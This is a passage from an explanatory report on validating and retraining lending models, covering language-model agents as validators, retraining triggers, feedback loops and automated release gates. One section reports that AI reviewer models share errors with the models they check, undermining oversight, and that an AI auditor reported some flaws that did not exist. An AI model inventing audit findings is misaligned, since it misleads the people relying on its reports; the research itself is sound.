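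A test on past data cannot show that a relationship makes causal sense. For example, people who apply for loans after midnight might default more often because people in financial trouble sleep badly. That pattern could hold for years, then fail when the lender advertises to nurses on night shifts. Someone who knows why the pattern exists may be able to predict when it will stop.

Language models can supply plausible explanations for almost any pattern, so they are a doubtful guide here. Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to list unexpected relationships in their unflawed stroke models. Of the 601 it found, 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang screened the list against the training data, 33% of the remaining relationships held in later patients. A plain statistical scan did about as well after the same screening,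 at 30%.

Finally, some models should not be built even though they would pass every test. The lender could build an accurate, stable and well-documented model that predicts which borrowers would accept a higher interest rate without shopping around. Whether to charge those people more depends on how the lender wants to treat its customers. The Federal Reserve makes the narrower point in its guidance that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misuses it.

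### Language-model agents as validators

A language model can read a collections memo, so an agent might catch some of what fixed tests miss. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala and colleagues, 2025) describes one "crew" of agents that develops models and another that validates them. In the validation crew, separate agents checked the documentation against a modelling guide, retrained the model to see whether the results matched, assessed its conceptual soundness and fed it distorted data. A judge agent reviewed their work, and a person directed the whole process. On a public credit-risk dataset, the distorted data cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 79.1%, a useful warning. But the researchers planted no faults, so the paper gives no detection rate, and they checked the agents' outputs by hand.

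One result from Okpala and colleagues suggests why planted faults matter. Their credit-card approval model scored about 99.9%, and its most important inputs included whether the applicant owned a mobile phone. An experienced validator would suspect that the answer had leaked into the inputs, since hardly anyone predicts missed payments that well. Okpala's team instead took the model's steady performance on distorted data as a sign that it had captured the patterns well.

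Experiments in 2026 did plant faults, and with much stronger models.

| Experiment | Faults the language model found | Faults that fixed checks found | Language model's alarms on clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Yang: flawed stroke models | 69 of 72 audits | 24 of 24 models | 21 of 24 audits |
| Dong: wrong results repeated in every file | 23 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Dong: faulty data | 65 of 140 | 92 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
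| Dong: faulty scientific code | 73% | Not tested | 36% |

The clearest gain is on wrong results repeated in every file, which the language model usually caught by working out the answer itself. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. On faulty data it did worse than the fixed checks and missed every duplicated row, but it found some swapped columns and mixed units that the checks had missed. Together, the model and the fixed checks caught 112 of the 140 faults.

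False alarms are the main drawback. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all of Liu and Yang's planted flaws and almost always put the flaw at the top of its list. But of the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these described real features of the model under review that were too small to matter, but about 15% of all checkable reports described something that was not there. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should test each report against the model under review before a person reads it. Their prompt named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind the prompt didn't name.

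Some alarms that look false are correct. Dong read the 12 flags on supposedly clean results and found that eight were right, because the test items themselves contained mistakes. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), a fixed gate and AI code review together stopped 64 of 65 planted defects. The reviewing models also rejected defect-free changes 113 times, though most of their objections pointed to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. A lender testing an agent should therefore read every alarm before counting any as false.

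Small changes to the instructions can change these figures substantially. Dong's auditor at first flagged 69% of correct scientific programs, partly because it treated a single step's failure to solve the whole problem as a fault. After Dong rewrote the task around the step, that figure fell to 36%, but the share of faulty programs it flagged also fell, from 88% to 73%. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study in which a language model's judgement changed when researchers only reordered the prompts and examples. So the lender has to treat the agent's instructions as part of the validation system, record each version, and retest the agent after every change to them or to the underlying model.

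The bank also has to work out what the agent adds to the fixed tests. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes crediting an agent only with faults that those tests do not already report. In a trial of this scoring method, a simple script that repeated the fixed tests' findings appeared to catch three of five planted faults but added nothing. When an agent finds something that a fixed test could have caught, the bank adds that test, so to earn credit next time the agent has to find faults that the larger set of tests misses. Nobody has yet tested a real agent with this protocol.

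Ahmadi Achachlouei also gives a formula for the staff time an agent must save to pay for itself. With a fixed cost of $100,000, running costs of $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, a bank with 50 validations needs to save 14 hours on each. The lender, with four a year, would need to save 167 hours per validation to recover the cost within a year. Showing that an agent is safe takes many trials. If it makes no serious mistakes in 12 independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 22%. A bank would need 299 cases without a serious mistake to lower that limit to 1%.

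### Sharing a model with the developer

Okpala and colleagues ran both the development crew and the validation crew largely on the same language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. If the model behind the developer agent lacks the information that a restructured loan can hide a default, the validator agent will lack it too.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a different model finds different mistakes, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and planted with 150 errors. Two reviews by Opus in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A weaker model from another company did no better than Opus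 reviewing its own work. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, which makes the comparison less reliable.

Dong found a larger gap on scientific code. When the model that had written the programs audited them, its detection rate for faulty programs was 47 percentage points lower than that of a model from another company. It also raised fewer false alarms, and the two models ran with different settings, so bias towards its own work is only one possible explanation.

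A reviewer model bought from another company may still make the same errors as the model it reviews. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes, and so do the most accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more alike as models become more capable. Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding reviewers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

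*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs both a different model and an outside reference to check against. For example, two agents from rival companies would probably both approve the lender's faulty candidate if they were given the same loan records and the same note that default means 90 days late. An agent that shared the developer's model but also had the bank statements would have a better chance of finding the error. The lender can use a different company's model for validation, start it in a fresh session and give it evidence that the developer's agent did not select.

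That still falls short of effective challenge, which requires the authority to get a model changed or stopped. The lender can authorize the agent to block a release, but if the developers say the agent is wrong, somebody has to decide what to do. That person needs to know enough about lending to disagree with either side.

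## Deciding when to retrain

The lender can fit a candidate model for almost nothing and automate most of its validation, but releasing one is expensive. Suppose each release costs $40,000, mostly in staff time for review, documentation and changes to the live system. The lender then needs a rule for deciding when a newer version is worth the money.

### Four policies

The simplest rule is to retrain on a fixed schedule. Every six months, software collects the loans whose outcomes have become known, fits a new version of the model to the last few years of those loans and sends it for testing. The schedule doesn't depend on whether anything has changed, so the lender sometimes pays for a version it didn't need and sometimes uses an outdated one for months.

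A drift alarm stores the distribution of each input in the training data, such as income. Each month it compares new applications with those distributions and starts retraining if the difference passes a threshold. It doesn't need repayment records, which makes it attractive to a lender that waits a year for them.

A performance trigger uses repayment records. As each month's loans come due, software calculates how well the model ranked the borrowers and how far its predicted default rate was from the actual one. Retraining starts if either result is clearly worse than when the model went live.

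Under a cost rule, the lender estimates how likely it is that the model has gone stale, how much a stale model would lose before the next refresh, and what a release costs. It retrains if the expected loss from waiting is larger than the cost of the release. It uses drift and recent performance only as evidence of whether the model is stale.

### Why a drift alarm is a poor trigger

Inputs can shift without making a model less accurate. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a set of 590,000 card transactions and found that 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted between the first half and the second. Models trained on the earlier data showed no consistent loss of accuracy on the later data. Large samples make tests more likely to flag harmless shifts. If the share of the lender's applicants under 25 rose from 20% to 21% between two quarters of 25,000 applications each, the change would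 be statistically significant on a standard test, though it would hardly affect defaults.

A model can also become less accurate without any visible shift in its inputs. Dasari generated artificial data in which the distribution of the inputs stayed the same, but their relationship to the outcome changed halfway through. Without retraining, a model's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and an alarm that monitored only the inputs would not have gone off. Rising rents could make the lender's model less accurate in the same way.

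An alarm also doesn't reflect the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) expresses that cost in units of prediction error. If the cost is 0.1, retraining once counts as much as getting 10% of one period's cases wrong. A policy's total cost is the sum of its error rates over all periods, plus the retraining cost multiplied by the number of retrainings.

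The paper's own method learns from the few models a firm has already trained. It uses a simple regression to forecast the error rate of current and future models, based on each model's training date, its age at the time being forecast and how much the data has shifted. The method then compares pessimistic estimates of the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model.

On electricity-market data, this forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was set at 0.1, and only 0.1 times when it was set at 0.9. ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, retrained about once at either setting. At the higher setting, ADWIN's total cost was 3.27, compared with 2.69 for the forecasting method and 2.68 for a schedule chosen with perfect foresight. The forecasting method had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets. On flight delays, an older cost-aware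 method called CARA did slightly better.

### Triggers against the calendar

Retraining on a calendar did surprisingly well in Dasari's main experiment, which had 3,933 runs and limited how many times each policy could retrain. When the data changed suddenly, models retrained on a calendar were 70.3% accurate afterwards, compared with 61.8% for a trigger based on recent errors and 61.4% for ADWIN, which also monitored errors here. When the change was gradual, the calendar's lead over ADWIN grew to 16 percentage points. The error trigger often used up its retrainings on random noise before the real change, while ADWIN tended to miss gradual change altogether. The triggers did better only when the data kept switching between two patterns, and that advantage could have been due to chance.

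The experiment favors calendar-based retraining in one respect. Retraining was free up to the limit, so a policy gained nothing by skipping one, whereas a lender that pays $40,000 per retraining would save that money. Dasari also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately, and expects delays to make the triggers perform worse.

The choice of policy hardly mattered when the model updated after every outcome, but about 164 of the lender's loans come due every day, and it could not validate a new version after each one. It is easier to apply the finding that a firm skips every other scheduled retraining if releasing a version takes longer than the interval between retrainings and only one release can be in progress at a time. A lender that planned to retrain every three months but needed four months for each release would release two new versions a year instead of four.

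*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared policies for updating a model, using 1.35 million loans granted between 2007 and 2018. The initial model was trained on loans made before 2010, and each policy was tested over the next nine years. Each retraining carried a penalty of 5 units and each recalibration a penalty of 1. The threshold policy did nothing when drift was low, recalibrated when drift was moderate and calibration was poor, and retrained when drift was high.

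| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Average yearly change in the two | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on thresholds | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The threshold policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, and it improved ranking by more than half as much as yearly retraining did. Those three actions account for 7 of the 12 cost units in the paper, and the other 5 may be for the initial training. Yearly recalibration made the predicted default rates more accurate on average but less steady, because each adjustment followed the quirks of a single year.

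The weakest part of Rahman and Tabassum's case is the claim they emphasise, that the threshold policy was the steadiest. Their measure counts improvements as instability, and the policies' uncertainty ranges overlap. They also chose the thresholds using the same nine years they judged the policy on, and assumed that each year's defaults were known by the end of that year.

For the hypothetical lender, steadiness would probably matter less than ranking. Retraining eight fewer times would save it $320,000 over nine years, or about $36,000 a year. If a default costs the lender $5,000, yearly retraining would pay for itself if the better ranking prevented more than about seven of its 3,000 defaults a year.

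Software could also learn by trial and error when to retrain a model. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested this on a model that predicts flight delays. Their program retrained the model far less often than a fixed schedule did and scored higher on F1, a measure that gives weight to catching the rarer delayed flights. But the model was barely better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about useful models. The program also made 169 updates instead of 8 when the researchers rewarded it for overall accuracy rather than F1.

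### Working out the cost of waiting

In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) compares a live model, which stays fixed between releases, with an ideal model that updates after every new observation. Katz calls the gap between them "learning debt". A firm can estimate this debt from signs such as the live model's errors in predicting recent outcomes. Katz argues that the firm should retrain when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of a needless release divided by the cost of keeping a stale model, but does not test this rule.

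Suppose that if the shift is real, the stale model would lose the lender $15,000 a month for the six months until the next scheduled refresh, or $90,000 in total. Releasing a new version now costs $40,000 whether or not the shift is real. The expected cost of waiting is $90,000 multiplied by the probability that the shift is real. The two costs are equal when that probability is 40/90, so the lender should retrain if it thinks a real shift is more than about 44% likely.

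A follow-up paper, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), expresses the threshold as the cost of a needless release divided by the sum of that cost and the excess loss from waiting. The excess loss is the lender's total loss from waiting minus the cost of a release, or $90,000 − $40,000 = $50,000. The threshold is again 44%, since 40/(40 + 50) = 40/90. A lender that used the full $90,000 as the excess loss would get 31% and retrain too often.

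The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Loss a release would prevent | Retrain if a shift is more likely than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | 44% |
| The next refresh is 12 months away | $180,000 | 22% |
| The next refresh is 3 months away | $45,000 | 89% |
| A release costs $20,000 | $90,000 | 22% |
| The release takes two months | $60,000 | 67% |
| The new version removes only a third of the loss | $30,000 | Never worthwhile |
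| A stale model loses $250,000 a month | $1.5 million | 3% |

At $5,000 per default, a loss of $15,000 a month means three extra defaults on top of the roughly 250 expected from a month's loans. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 15 either way, so a performance trigger would almost never detect the shift in the original example. A loss of $250,000 a month means the default rate has risen by one percentage point. The lender should act on even weak evidence of a shift that large, provided a new version of the model would prevent the losses.

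To use the rule, the lender needs the probability that its model has gone stale, which a drift alarm can help estimate. Suppose the model goes stale in one half-year out of ten, and the alarm sounds in 80% of those periods but also in 20% of the others. When it sounds, the probability that the model is stale is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, and the lender should keep its current model. Katz suggests assuming a higher starting probability around events such as a price change. If the lender has just begun advertising to a new group and sets the starting probability at 30%, the same alarm raises it to 63%, and the lender should retrain.

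The rule looks only one step ahead, as the follow-up paper acknowledges. Suppose there is a 50% probability that the shift is real, and another month of evidence would settle whether it is. Retraining now costs $40,000, and waiting for the scheduled refresh costs $45,000 on average. If the lender waits a month and then retrains only if the shift is real, it pays an average of $27,500. So when good evidence is about to arrive, waiting can make sense even though the probability is above the threshold.

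The follow-up paper also simulated several policies under 72 combinations of shift and cost. Retraining whenever learning debt passed a tuned threshold cost about a third less overall than a tuned calendar, but only slightly less than a tuned detector that accumulates evidence of worsening predictions. Policies that estimated the expected loss and compared it with the cost of retraining usually beat the calendar but rarely beat that detector. The lender might therefore use the 44% calculation to decide roughly how sensitive its trigger should be, then tune the trigger on old records.

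Katz, who works at Airbnb, adds an example from the company's forecasts of how far ahead guests book. After a payment policy change in January 2024, the learning-debt rule called for retraining within six weeks, 16 weeks before the next scheduled date. The data is private and covers only one policy change.

### Broken data and late outcomes

Automatic retraining is especially dangerous just after a data feed breaks. Suppose a tenth of applicants come through the partner website that reports monthly income as annual. A model retrained on these records learns that an annual income of $4,000 is fairly safe, and then underestimates the risk of applicants who really earn that little.

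Katz suggests comparing the live model with a small "shadow" model fitted to recent data. If both predict badly, the data may be at fault. If only the live model does, conditions have probably changed. But this comparison would miss the income error, because the shadow model could learn what the new numbers mean and predict better than the live model, just as it would after a real change. The date and source of the change are better clues, because a fault usually appears overnight in one field from one supplier.

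Software should stop retraining when it detects such a jump, and a person should find the cause. The lender has time for this because the affected loans will not enter the training data until their outcomes are known a year later. The lender should mark the suspect records as they arrive, because people may not remember a year later what happened to the form.

Late outcomes also limit what retraining can achieve. Suppose rents rise in July and the lender retrains the following January. The newest loans with known outcomes were made a year earlier, so their borrowers paid the higher rents for only half of that year. Borrowers who took out loans a few months before that were hardly affected by the higher rents during the period used to measure their outcomes. The new version would mostly reflect the period before the rise, and might remove too little of the loss to justify releasing it.

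Including newer loans and counting every borrower who has not yet defaulted as good understates the default rate. If a third of defaults happen in the first six months, a group of six-month-old loans with a true default rate of 5% will have an observed rate of about 1.7%. The model would learn that whatever distinguishes recent borrowers makes them safer. This error shows up as a default rate that looks low for the newest loans and climbs as they age.

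Software can avoid the error without human involvement by training only on loans that have reached 12 months and by comparing this year's loans at six months with last year's at the same age. But if losses are growing and retraining cannot yet help, the lender may need to lend less by moving the approval cut-off, and a person should decide whether to do so.

### Applicants the lender never observes

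A lender learns about repayment only from people it approves, so retraining may not correct a model that overestimates a group's risk. Suppose the lender makes 40 loans to people in an unfamiliar occupation whose true default rate is 5%. There is about a one-in-seven chance that four or more of them default, an observed rate of 10% or higher. If the retrained model predicts that rate for the group, and the lender declines anyone whose predicted risk is above 8%, the lender stops lending to the group and gets no new records that could show the mistake. If the model underestimated the group's risk instead, the lender would keep lending to them, see the defaults and correct the model.

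With 20 such groups, the lender would wrongly shut out about three by chance. Retraining more often would not correct this, and tests on approved borrowers would not reveal it. The signs are that a group's approval rate falls towards zero and the number of its members in the training data shrinks from one version to the next.

Software can count both and alert a person. The remedy is exploration, which here means lending to a few applicants the model would reject. Someone has to decide how much the lender will risk losing on them.

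### Models that change what they predict

A model can also change the behaviour of the people it scores. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Retraining on the results can then confirm the prediction.

Suppose the lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, and the actual default rate for one group of borrowers is 4% plus half of the predicted rate. If the model predicts 4%, 6% default. The retrained model predicts 6%, and 7% default. The predictions eventually settle at 8%, where they match the outcomes. The model would pass any calibration test, although half of the defaults come from the lender's own pricing.

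Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. They prove that retraining reaches a stable point if ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data responds to a change in the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function that training minimises, and β is an upper limit on how quickly that function's slope can change. When the data responds too strongly, retraining may never settle. In the lender's example, if each predicted point of risk added 1.2 points of actual risk, the predictions would go from 4% to 8.8% to 14.6% and keep climbing. Perdomo and colleagues also construct a case in which a high prediction causes a low outcome and a low prediction causes a high one, so successive versions of the model alternate for ever.

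In a later paper, *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) allow people's response to depend on their current circumstances as well as on the model. Some groups then adapt faster than others because they get information and resources sooner. For instance, if the lender's model favoured applicants with few credit cards, those who heard about it first would close their spare accounts first.

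*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even when the model strongly influences the outcome. This requires that part of the outcome not depend on the model, and that training penalize large predictions heavily enough. With a suitable penalty, the climbing predictions in the example would settle at 13.3%, but 20% of the borrowers would default. For a second group with a base rate of 2% instead of 4%, both figures would be half as large. The model would still rank the two groups correctly, but it would badly understate the risk of each.

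That might be good enough for a lender that only ranks applicants, but not for one that sets interest rates. Even the ranking can fail if high rates hurt some borrowers more than others. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, and a lender that rejects whole groups breaks that assumption.

Hardt's method can also estimate the strength of a feedback loop from three successive versions. In the first example, the predictions rise from 4% to 6% to 7%. The second rise is half as large as the first, so the feedback is one half. This works only if nothing else changes. The lender needs at least a year to see how borrowers respond to each version, so the calculation would take more than two years, and the economy would probably change in that time. A more practical test is to compare similar borrowers who received different interest rates just before and just after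 a release.

If that test finds an effect, or if successive versions keep moving in the same direction or back and forth without an outside cause, the software should stop releasing new versions. A person then has to decide whether to change how the lender uses the predictions, for example by capping the interest rate it charges borrowers with high risk scores.

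## Approving new versions automatically without a slow loss of quality

The lender's release gate compares each candidate with the incumbent on about 15,000 loans. The simplest automatic gate would release any candidate that scored higher. Over the years, it would release many versions that are no better than the ones they replace, and some that are worse, even though each decision would look sensible. Measured gains tend to be larger than real ones, for three reasons.

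One risk is that software picks the winner from many candidates, so a model can win by chance. Suppose chance typically moves the measured difference in AUC between two similar models by half a point (0.005) either way. If the lender fits eight candidates that are no better than the incumbent, and their errors are independent, the best of them will look about 0.7 points better on average. With 50 candidates, the best will look about 1.1 points better.

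Repeated testing has a similar effect even with one candidate at a time. Suppose the gate passes 5% of candidates that are no better than the incumbent. If the lender tests one such candidate every quarter, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes within five years.

The lender can also mislead itself by using earlier test results to design later candidates, then testing them on the same data. For example, dropping one input might raise the score only because of a few unusual defaulters among the 15,000 test loans. If the software keeps the change and builds its next candidates on it, each round fits the model more closely to those loans. New test loans arrive every quarter, which limits the problem between releases, but a search program or an AI agent might try hundreds of candidates on the same loans within a quarter.

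### Bio-creep

Regulators can approve a new drug if it is not much worse than an existing one. If they compare each new drug only with the last one approved, small losses can add up. Statisticians call this decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the term to updates of medical software and simulated different policies for approving them.

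The acceptance test from Feng and colleagues measures sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model catches, and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A candidate is acceptable if it is better than the reference model on at least one measure and no more than a margin ε worse on either. The researchers set ε at five percentage points.

The margin allows quality to decline over successive versions, because each version is compared only with the one before. A version that loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity is acceptable, and so is a successor that then loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 points of sensitivity. After both updates, the model is 1.25 points worse on both measures than the original.

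In one simulation, Feng and colleagues gave each policy a stream of candidates that deteriorated in this way over 200 steps. In a second, the candidates improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. In a third, the developer kept refitting the same type of model to a growing dataset. The table gives the sensitivity of the model in use, measured at the end of the first two simulations and averaged over the third.

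| Policy | A candidate must pass against | Steady deterioration | Ups and downs | Growing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | No candidates accepted | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Approve everything | Nothing | Useless model | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | The original version | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| Controlled | Every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

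The controlled policy tests a candidate against all approved versions, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first failure. It also has an error budget, which requires the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 steps to stay below 0.2. Each new candidate uses some of the budget, and the policy gets that amount back once the candidate's tests leave the window.

When candidates got steadily worse, the reset policy approved about nine updates and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. The controlled policy approved about one, and sensitivity fell only to 0.778. Comparing candidates with the original version worked as well as the controlled policy in this simulation but badly in the second, because a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original.

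Strict approval delays improvements when the candidates are good. With a growing dataset, nearly every candidate was an improvement, and approving everything gave the best average performance by a wide margin. The stricter policies had almost caught up by the end of the run, but until then patients would have had a weaker model.

The controlled policy failed when the ranking of models changed over time. In that simulation, each candidate was worse than the current model on average but looked better at certain times. The models the policy deployed had an average sensitivity of 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before relying on such a policy. The lender could evaluate several old versions on each quarter's loans and see whether their order holds. The order might change if, for example, one version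 ranks borrowers best when jobs are plentiful and another does so in a recession.

Even with stable rankings, no policy they studied could limit errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The lender's pre-approved change plan, which expires after 15 months, fits this pattern. The plan already limits the total change in the approval rate since the last version a person approved. A gate that tolerates small losses of AUC needs a similar limit on the total loss.

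### How many accepted updates are no better

Feng and colleagues set the quality of their simulated candidates, so their results cannot show how often real updates are false improvements, which look better in testing but are no better on new data. Sunaryono measured this rate in *BRIDGE* (October 2026) on 76 real datasets and clinical tasks and 1,400 artificial tasks. Each trial started with a standard model and a set of possible changes, usually 173, such as a different decision threshold or a mixture with other models. A naive rule picked the change with the best validation score and accepted it if it beat the current model. Sunaryono then scored the accepted updates on data not used to choose them.

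Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the naively accepted updates were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. Of the updates that gained half a point or less in validation, 38% to 64% were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

BRIDGE is a gate designed to block such updates. It splits the labelled data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them and scores it on the third, then repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. It pools the test predictions and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance. It accepts the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in at least 95% of the resamples, and then uses all three parts to choose the version to release.

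In the table, a good update is one that gained more than half a point on the separate data. The last two columns compare BRIDGE with the naive rule.

| Collection | False improvements, naive rule | False improvements, BRIDGE | Good updates that BRIDGE refused | Share of the naive rule's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% | 58% | 66% |
| Artificial tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% | 45% | 75% |
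| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% | 20% | 94% |
| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 65% |
| 14 public datasets from OpenML | 25.6% | 1.0% | 66% | 49% |

BRIDGE therefore refused between a fifth and two-thirds of the good updates. In every collection, the naive rule of accepting every update that looked better produced more total improvement, even with false improvements included. Whether BRIDGE is worth using depends on what a release costs. On the 11 new datasets, the naive rule accepted 97 updates per 100 decisions and BRIDGE accepted 26. Those 26 gained about 3.9 points each on average, and the other 71 about 0.7. A website that can change its model for free might want all 97, but a lender that pays $40,000 per release would probably do better with the 26. The lender could also retest a refused candidate when more loans come due, as long as it counts that as another test.

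The lender can get most of this protection without BRIDGE. On the new datasets, a corrected t-test, with the candidate chosen again in each split of the data, let through 2.3% false improvements. It also accepted more good updates than BRIDGE, 30 per 100 decisions compared with 25. Choosing a candidate on two-thirds of the data and testing it on the rest kept false improvements to 1.3%, but accepted only about half as many updates as BRIDGE. All three methods use separate data to choose an update and to judge it.

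Sunaryono tested single decisions, each starting again from a standard model, so the results are weak evidence about 20 releases in a row or about drift. An update can also pass the gate and still change the service drastically. In the clinical tasks, the measure treated one correctly flagged patient as worth four false alarms. The updates that BRIDGE accepted raised the number of patients flagged per 1,000 from 98 to 386, adding 91 real cases and 197 false alarms. A hospital would want a person to approve that increase in workload, just as the lender's plan sends large changes in the approval rate to a person.

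### Searching for months against the same test data

BRIDGE makes one decision on one dataset, but a program that keeps improving a model needs a decision every round, often from the same test cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) introduced REUSE, a gate for this situation. It accounts for choosing among candidates, repeated tests and candidates designed from earlier results.

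In the experiment, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Each of the 30 runs lasted 200 rounds and used the same 2,000 test cases throughout. Another 50,000 cases, which no method could use, showed whether each accepted version was really better.

A simple rule that always accepted the largest measured gain promoted 390 versions over the 30 runs, and 75 of them were no better than the version they replaced. REUSE promoted 97, all real improvements. Yet the final models were almost equally accurate, gaining an average of 7.04 percentage points with the simple rule and 7.02 with REUSE. With 10,000 test cases, the simple rule promoted 71 versions that were no better than the ones they replaced, REUSE again promoted none, and both gained 7.19 points.

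The near-tie means false promotions did little lasting damage in this experiment. The worst lost 0.9 points, and 200 rounds gave the search plenty of time to make up such losses. No run under the simple rule gained more than 7.5 points in total, so by the end many had probably found most of the gains that search could find. If only final accuracy mattered and releases were free, these results would give the lender little reason to prefer REUSE.

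But the lender releases at most four versions a year, so 200 rounds would take at least 50 years. A falsely promoted version could decide applications for months before a better one replaced it. The simple rule also promoted 13 versions per run, about ten more than REUSE. At $40,000 each, the extra promotions would cost the lender about $390,000. On the reused test cases, the simple rule's final models also appeared 0.43 points better than they were, compared with 0.05 for REUSE.

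REUSE was also accurate partly because it screened candidates on 20,000 separate development cases before trying them on the 2,000 test cases. The simple rule's language model received development results too, but the rule chose candidates by test score. Sun and colleagues ran a variant of REUSE that sent a candidate to the test every round, and it promoted only about one version per run. A lender with few loan records to spare for development should therefore expect slower progress than the main experiment suggests.

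### Working out the error budget

REUSE returns to the search only which candidate it accepted, if any, and no scores. Later candidates can therefore depend on the test data only through the sequence of past decisions. Sun and colleagues count every possible sequence and divide the permitted error among all the comparisons those sequences could lead to.

Suppose the search has reached round t with p promotions so far, and each round has K candidates. The promotions could have happened in C(t−1, p) sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories. Each history leads to K new candidates, so there are C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) possible comparisons.

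REUSE gives round t a share 1/[t(t+1)] of the total error level α. Within the round, it gives the case of p promotions a share 1/[(p+1)(p+2)]. Dividing equally among the comparisons leaves each with an error allowance of

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

The shares for the rounds (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, and so do the shares for the promotions. The probability of ever accepting a false improvement therefore stays below α, however long the search runs.

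The test itself looks only at cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate were no better, it would be expected to win at most half of them. Let d be the share of test cases on which the two versions differ in this way, and n the number of test cases. The smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is then about

√(2 × d × ln(2/δ) / n).

The 2 inside the logarithm is there because REUSE spends half of δ on the test and the other half on estimating a lower limit for the size of the gain. With α = 0.05, eight candidates a round, 10% disagreement and 10,000 test cases, the numbers are:

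| | Round 1 | Round 50, after three promotions |
|---|---|---|
| Share for the round | 1/2 | 1/2,550 |
| Share for the number of promotions | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Possible comparisons | 8 | About 75 million |
| Error allowance δ | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| ln(2/δ) | 7.2 | 32.7 |
| Smallest reliably detectable gain | 1.2 points | 2.6 points |

The error allowance shrinks by a factor of more than 100 billion, but the smallest detectable gain only about doubles because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. Even so, the required gain grows while improvements usually get smaller, so a long search will eventually stop promoting anything. To detect a gain of 1.2 points in round 50, the lender would need about 46,000 test cases. If it instead had 10,000 fresh cases every round, it would not have to count histories, and the smallest detectable gain in round 50 would be about 1.7 points.

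The lender gets fresh loans every quarter, so it needs the full calculation only for searches within a quarter. Keeping test results from the developers would be harder, because explaining what is wrong with a model is a large part of effective challenge. Validators could keep the scores for auditors, but if they told the developers which borrowers a rejected candidate had misjudged, the guarantee would no longer hold for later candidates tested on the same loans. The lender could let validators explain freely and then retire the test loans they discussed. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the test cases, which nobody can promise when the test loans were made a year ago.

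### Other ways to certify updates

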